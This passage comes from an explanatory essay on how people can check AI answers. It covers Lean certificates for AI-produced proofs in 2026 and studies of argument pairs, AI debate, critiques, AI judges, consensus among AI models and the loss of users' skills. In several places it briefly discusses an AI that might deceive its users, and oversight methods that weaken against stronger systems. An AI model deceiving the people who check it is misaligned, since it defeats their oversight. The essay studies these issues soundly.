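The other question is whether the formal statement means what people intended, which is harder to settle because Lean cannot check a statement against their intentions. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Someone who forgets this may write down a different theorem from the one they had in mind. A formal statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because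 no such primes exist. Similarly, if a long statement contains assumptions that nothing could satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of it even though the theorem can never be applied.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question. This requires knowing the subject and Lean, but it is usually far less work than following the proof, which might run to hundreds of pages when the statement and its definitions take up only a few.

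### The proofs of 2026

The way mathematicians validated AI results changed considerably during 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof at OpenAI's request and wrote a companion paper explaining it. When OpenAI published ten more results in August, it supplied Lean certificates. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a certificate requires far fewer resources than expert reading for every result after the first.

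On 6 October, OpenAI released proofs concerning 372 open problems. Expert readers could hardly have kept up with that many. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are sometimes easy to check by hand. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

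The local smoothing conjecture is a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models produced a proof on 18 October and formalised it the next day in Lean, which checks proofs by computer. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before anyone had time to study the argument.

Many of them found such proofs hard to learn from. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the papers from AI companies as "almost impenetrable to human minds". The best documented example is OpenAI's 166-page proof from September that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human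 understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting but did not yet teach mathematicians much. Both believed the proof was correct.

Specialists had similar trouble with one of the August results, on a problem in quantum computing. Yuen had worked on the problem for a couple of years as a graduate student, but reports in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the Lean proof gave him no understanding and that the key idea was buried in the written version.

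The Navier-Stokes proof also showed that the written version and the certificate can contain different arguments. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, people who study the paper to understand the result are studying an argument that Lean has not checked. This does not make the theorem less certain, but their understanding of it could still contain a mistake.

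Outsiders have much less evidence for judging an answer when there is nothing to check. In October, OpenAI said that its models had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Everyone else is in the position of Hardwig's layperson. They can consider OpenAI's record in mathematics, which is now very strong, and its interest in announcing a success, but for now they have to wait for the committee.

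### What understanding adds

Even when Lean can establish that a theorem is true, mathematicians want to understand the proof, partly because people who understand an answer can tell when it answers the wrong question.

Suppose every known method for solving some problem about a list of *n* numbers takes about *n*² steps. A programmer asks an AI whether a faster method exists, and the AI proves that there is one that takes about *n*^1.999 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by only about 2 percent, and any extra work in each step could easily cancel the gain. Someone who knew only that the theorem was true might still expect faster software. The theorem shows only what is possible in principle, so a programmer who wants a faster program needs to ask a different question.

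Patients can ask the wrong question too. The person with the new prescription asked whether simvastatin and clarithromycin were safe together. A pharmacist would probably also ask whether azithromycin would work instead, because knowing that the problem is a blocked enzyme helps them look for an antibiotic that doesn't block it. The patient could get a correct "no" without learning that another antibiotic might work.

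Understanding also lets people use an answer elsewhere. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved on OpenAI's result about unit distances within weeks, which they could hardly have done if they had only known that it was valid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes another counterexample that people constructed largely by themselves but with direct inspiration from the AI's proof.

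The possibility of using an answer elsewhere is a good reason for somebody to understand it, but not for every user to. Only a few people need to do the work of improving an answer or adapting it to other problems, and AI systems may come to do most of that work too. Someone who uses a verified result to design a bridge or a cipher doesn't have to be able to improve on it.

A third benefit is noticing when a source has become less reliable, which an overall track record shows only slowly. Suppose an AI has made 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and an update then raises its error rate from 1 to 10 percent. After another 100 answers it will have made about 20 mistakes in 1,100, so its record will still be more than 98 percent accurate. A pharmacist who recognises individual mistakes would probably become suspicious within a few dozen answers, while a layperson might not notice at all.

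A hospital can also catch such a change by testing the AI on questions with known answers after every update, as Ferrario and colleagues recommend. Formal proofs avoid the problem because Lean checks each proof separately. If next year's model is worse at mathematics, more of its proofs will fail, but the ones that pass will be as certain as before. Understanding is therefore most valuable as a safeguard where nobody can check answers one at a time and mistakes take a long time to discover.

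### The part of the recognition condition that survives

For an answer to be demonstrable, Laughlin and Ellis required that people who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution. This is too strong a requirement to place on everyone who accepts an answer. Mathematicians who cannot follow the proof of the local smoothing conjecture have better grounds for believing it than Kempe's readers had for believing his flawed proof, which they could follow.

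A weaker version of the condition still holds. Someone has to know enough about the question to say what would count as a correct answer, and the person who decides has to know enough to tell whether the evidence they rely on, such as a formal proof, a track record or an expert's word, is good evidence for this question.

For local smoothing, someone has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the 1991 conjecture, and everyone else needs to know that this was done and what a Lean certificate establishes. The student with the cubic equation has to realise that substituting a number for *x* can confirm that it is a solution, but not that there are no others. The patient doesn't need to know any pharmacology, but does need to know that a pharmacist can judge the AI's warning better than a second chatbot that may have learned from the same text.

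Premise 3 is false because people can establish that an answer is correct without understanding why. Premise 2 is true only if recognising a reliable sign of correctness counts as recognising correctness. The argument's conclusion still holds for users whose only evidence is the AI's overall track record. They cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so they do no better than if they simply deferred to it. To do better, they need evidence about the particular answer. Lean provides this for mathematics, but no comparable program can check a diagnosis or a piece of legal advice.

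## Ways to make AI answers easier to check

When no program can check an answer, people may still find ways to make it more demonstrable. The AI system can supply better material with its answer, another judge can examine the answer, or the user can learn more. Researchers have tried all three, with mixed results.

### Arguments for both answers

One way to help people judge an answer is to also show them the case against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with people who knew the AI was usually but not always right. In Study 1, each of 192 people answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An early OpenAI model (the paper names GPT-3.5 in one place and GPT-4 in another) had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants made a guess,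 talked to the model and could then change their answer. Half first read two arguments by the model, one for each option.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the model alone scored 75 percent. Participants who read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, those who read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs replication. The arguments seem to have made people less willing to defer, since those who read them moved less towards the model's answer.

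Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, so participants rejected 38 percent of the model's wrong answers. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18 percent of its right answers, which means they rejected wrong answers about twice as often as right ones. To beat an AI that is right 75 percent of the time on two-option questions, they would have to reject its wrong answers more than three times as often as its right ones.

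Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out how people had avoided the wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time. In another 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Noticing a contradiction takes no legal or medical training, so it is a promising method for laypeople. But it doesn't work on a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives people competently.

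In Study 2, people had more time and could use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was again right 75 percent of the time. Half also got a list of things to look up, also written by GPT-4. For a question about how to say "I could do nothing but cry" in Lojban, one suggestion was to find the exact meanings of the two possible verbs, which anyone could do with a dictionary. But experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. People with the list scored 73 percent, and people without it scored 74 percent.

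After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any one of its claims took this as support for the conclusion. Offering some participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73 percent. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people who had seen one, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first does harm, but seeing it doesn't seem to have helped much.

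The researchers also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy requires no checking, and it becomes less useful as models can correctly answer more of the questions people can.

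### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a person decides who is right. Supporters hope that falsehoods are harder to defend than to expose. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, judge claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debates between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single AI adviser.

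That adviser, however, argued for a randomly assigned answer and so was wrong about half of the time. The published counts imply that people ended up agreeing with it in 84 percent of sessions when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong, almost the same rates as in Recchia and colleagues' first study. If people accepted answers at these rates from an adviser that was right 75 percent of the time, their accuracy would be

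$$0.75\times0.84+0.25\times0.37\approx0.72$$

This is slightly better than the result with debate. On these figures, debate beats a single adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70 percent of the time. Debate therefore looks more useful as protection against an unreliable or dishonest AI than as a way to improve on a good one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with stronger debaters and less familiar topics. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Those who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, while those with a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

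The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but some of it may be regression to the mean, because the judges in that group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, which is too few to show that 57.6 percent is better than guessing or that the two final scores differ by more than chance.

Some of the other participants discussed the debate with one another after reading it, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 percent. Discussion helps much more with the Linda puzzle, where a person who sees the solution can prove it to everyone else. These participants had all read the same transcript, and probably none of them could prove which debater was right.

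### Pointing out a single mistake

A critique can direct readers to a single claim, rather than giving them many to weigh as a debate does. In the false proof that 2 = 1, for instance, readers can confirm the division by zero as soon as someone points it out.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) provides some evidence that judging criticism takes less ability than answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7 percent of the questions correctly, but its verdicts matched those of the far stronger GPT-5.4 on 95.3 percent of critiques. The verdicts could also match because most critiques deserved the same one, so this figure alone doesn't show that a weak model can tell good critiques from bad ones.

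Critiques can help people too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. *ExCritique* (2026) is an interactive tool for examining AI-written explanations. In a short, timed task, participants using it found more faulty explanations than those using a simpler tool. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) trains an AI to judge one proposed error at a time so that it can filter solutions before experts review them.

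A valid critique shows that an argument is flawed, but an argument can be flawed even if nobody has found a valid critique of it. Readers must also be able to tell real flaws from invented ones. This is easy when a critique points out a division by zero, but a patient told that an AI has confused two antibiotics may be no better able to judge that criticism than the original advice.

### Measuring demonstrability in AI teams

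In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) applied Laughlin and Ellis's concept of demonstrability to teams made up entirely of AI models. Three models discussed each problem several times, each time under a different set of rules that the team had developed on practice problems. One rule required a model to challenge any early consensus. Each discussion produced a written solution, and one of the models then chose among them by looking for flaws in the reasoning.

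On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team of models was right 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 48.8 percent for its best member. Under "truth wins", it would have scored 59.0 percent, so the models, like Shaw's groups with the second puzzle, solved some problems that none of them had solved alone. On one problem, o3-mini found the right method but miscounted some prime factors, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed it.

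Another team worked on questions of knowledge and logic. It produced at least one correct candidate for 87.9 percent of the problems but chose a correct one for only 72.8 percent, below the 79.6 percent expected under truth wins. The team had trouble both finding and recognising right answers. The 87.9 percent somewhat overstates how often it worked out the answer, because many of the questions were multiple-choice and a pool of up to ten candidates will sometimes contain the right option by luck.

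To measure demonstrability, the researchers took problems for which a team had written both correct and incorrect solutions. Ten outside models read one of each and picked the one they thought was correct. The eight benchmarks ranked almost the same by the share of correct picks as by the team's gain over its best member (Spearman correlation 0.90, where 1 means an identical order). The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, shows how often the team chose a correct answer when it had at least one.

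| Benchmark | Demonstrability | Best member's accuracy | Team's gain (points) | Chose a correct answer when it had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 0.687 | 42.2% | 29.0 | 97% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.559 | 40.0% | 20.8 | 83% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.550 | 64.4% | 20.3 | 91% |
| BBEH (logic) | 0.537 | 45.3% | 10.7 | 71% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.534 | 72.7% | 7.3 | 85% |
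| HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | 0.519 | 26.3% | 13.1 | 72% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.517 | 79.7% | 2.7 | 91% |
| TheoremQA (physics) | 0.423 | 71.1% | 6.1 | 95% |

Pappu and colleagues suggest that teams gain more when their members can recognise correct reasoning. But they have only eight data points, three of them from successive years of the same competition, and they did not vary how demonstrable a task was to see whether the gain would change. Teams also have more to gain where their best member is weak, and ranking the benchmarks by that member's error rate gives a correlation of 0.76 with the gain.

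If recognition explained the gains, teams should also have chosen correct answers more reliably on the more demonstrable benchmarks. The last column shows almost no such tendency (a Spearman correlation of 0.07). This is a rough test, because the column includes problems where every candidate answer was correct, so choosing took no skill.

Most of the demonstrability scores are close to 0.5, which is chance level, and the panel scored below chance on physics. The panel consisted of small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Since demonstrability depends on the audience, the benchmarks might rank differently with a panel of current models. The teams' models were also far weaker than the best available, which solve some of these benchmarks almost completely.

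The method could be useful for studying human users. Researchers could first show people pairs of right and wrong AI solutions to see how well they tell the two apart, and then test whether they benefit from the AI's help. That way, researchers would avoid the circular reasoning of inferring demonstrability from success.

### When AI models agree

Agreement among several AI judges may not be much more reliable than a single judge's verdict, because groups of AI models can agree too easily. Shao had language models replay the 100 human discussions of the Wason selection task, with each AI agent starting from one participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1 percent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent of the AI groups when the model ran in chat mode and 95.6 percent when it ran in reasoning mode.

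On the original puzzle, 84 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on the correct cards and 12 percent on wrong ones. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logical structure. Almost all the groups still agreed, but 74 percent of them now agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimous groups were therefore right seven times out of eight on the original puzzle but only one time in four on the reworded one.

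Much of the agreement in chat mode came from discussion. When agents could see one another's messages, the share of groups in full agreement rose from 31 to 87 percent, and the share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 5 to 32 percent.

Shao studied whether AI groups can stand in for human ones, and told the agents to start from people's answers, which were often wrong. The results therefore don't show how often AI judges would agree on a wrong answer if they formed their own views. Carro and colleagues also gave their AI judges initial beliefs, and found a similar shift towards the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, 25 percent of outnumbered judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 percent of judges in the majority. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, however, discussion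 raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent.

### Choosing a judge

A single AI judge can miss the same kinds of mistakes people miss. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for solving open mathematical problems, in which an AI critic reviews each proof. The critic accepted one proof that human referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited papers did not prove. It also kept rejecting another proof that the referees thought needed only minor revisions. On a third problem, a critic that had followed the work accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a fresh critic rejected them all.

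*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) includes ten cases in which human annotators agreed that an AI agent had committed to something too early. The benchmark's own scoring marked all ten as failures, but both AI judges passed them.

A user who relies on an AI judge therefore has to know whether that judge is good. This recognition problem is easier to solve for a judge than for each answer, because testing a judge once can support its verdicts on thousands of later answers, and the user doesn't have to do the testing. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a two-stage test. Experts must first show that they apply the same standards consistently, and the AI judge must then reproduce their decisions on answers set aside for this test.

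The target there is an F1 score above 0.70. F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are right with the share of real problems it flags. A judge could score 0.71 and still miss 29 percent of the problems, so its approval doesn't guarantee that there are none.

This stage is hard to do without experts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, acknowledges that its screening cannot show whether any judge is correct without comparing it to an expert.

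A test of a judge must also include enough wrong answers. Suppose an AI gets 95 out of 100 questions right. A judge that approves every answer agrees with the experts on 95. Another judge catches four of the five mistakes but rejects five correct answers, so it agrees with the experts on only 94. The second judge scores slightly lower, but only one of the 91 answers it approves is wrong, compared with five of the 100 the first judge approves.

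Testers can plant errors to get enough wrong answers. *EduPanel* (2026) used this method to test whether experts could supervise an AI judge that rates teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the judge's correct outputs. They also often left their own ratings unchanged after noticing a problem, revising 21 percent of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. Expert review of an AI judge's verdicts is therefore a weak safeguard unless the experts act on the problems they notice.

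A judge that is good enough today may also be too weak for a later AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study that used four games to model oversight. Every method became less successful as the system being overseen grew stronger.

### What users can learn and lose

General advice about questioning an AI may not be enough. In Study 1, Recchia and colleagues gave all participants tips such as asking the model for specific facts before the main question, and asking separately whether each option was true or false. Participants still did worse than the model alone. Since everyone got the advice, the study can't show whether it helped.

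Teaching people a little about the subject might work better. Teachers could look for facts that take a few minutes to learn and help students check many answers, such as the fact that a cubic equation has at most three solutions. Students might also be more likely to use what they know if they decide what a good solution needs before seeing the AI's, as the trainee physics teachers did.

Using AI could weaken the skills that people need to check its answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants practised on problems with help from GPT-5 and others practised without it, then everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

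| Experiment | Right, after practice with AI | Right, after practice without AI | Skipped, after practice with AI | Skipped, after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 (reading comprehension) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Experiment 2 screened participants using a test without AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping in Experiment 2 could be due to chance.

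In Experiment 2, 61 percent of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

These experiments measured solving immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts or whether people became worse at checking. The results still give some reason for concern, because the simplest way to check a sum with fractions is to do it again. Checking also takes persistence, and someone who gives up on a problem sooner may be quicker to accept an answer without checking it. If the effect lasts,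 the people who rely on AI most could become the least likely to notice its mistakes.

### What the user still has to know

Better material helps only users who know enough to judge it. If an AI gave the student two of the three solutions to the cubic equation, a critic could point out that 3 is also a solution, and the student could confirm this in a few seconds. A debate about whether azithromycin affects the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin would leave the patient with two plausible arguments and no way to choose between them.

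An AI judge would suit the patient better, provided pharmacists had tested it on drug interactions, including false warnings. The patient would only need to know that this test took place and that it covered this kind of question. They would still accept any mistake the judge missed.

Learning the subject takes the user the most effort, and nobody can do it for every question they might ask. But a patient who takes simvastatin for years could learn which common drugs interact with it, and then catch some mistakes that both the AI and its judge missed.
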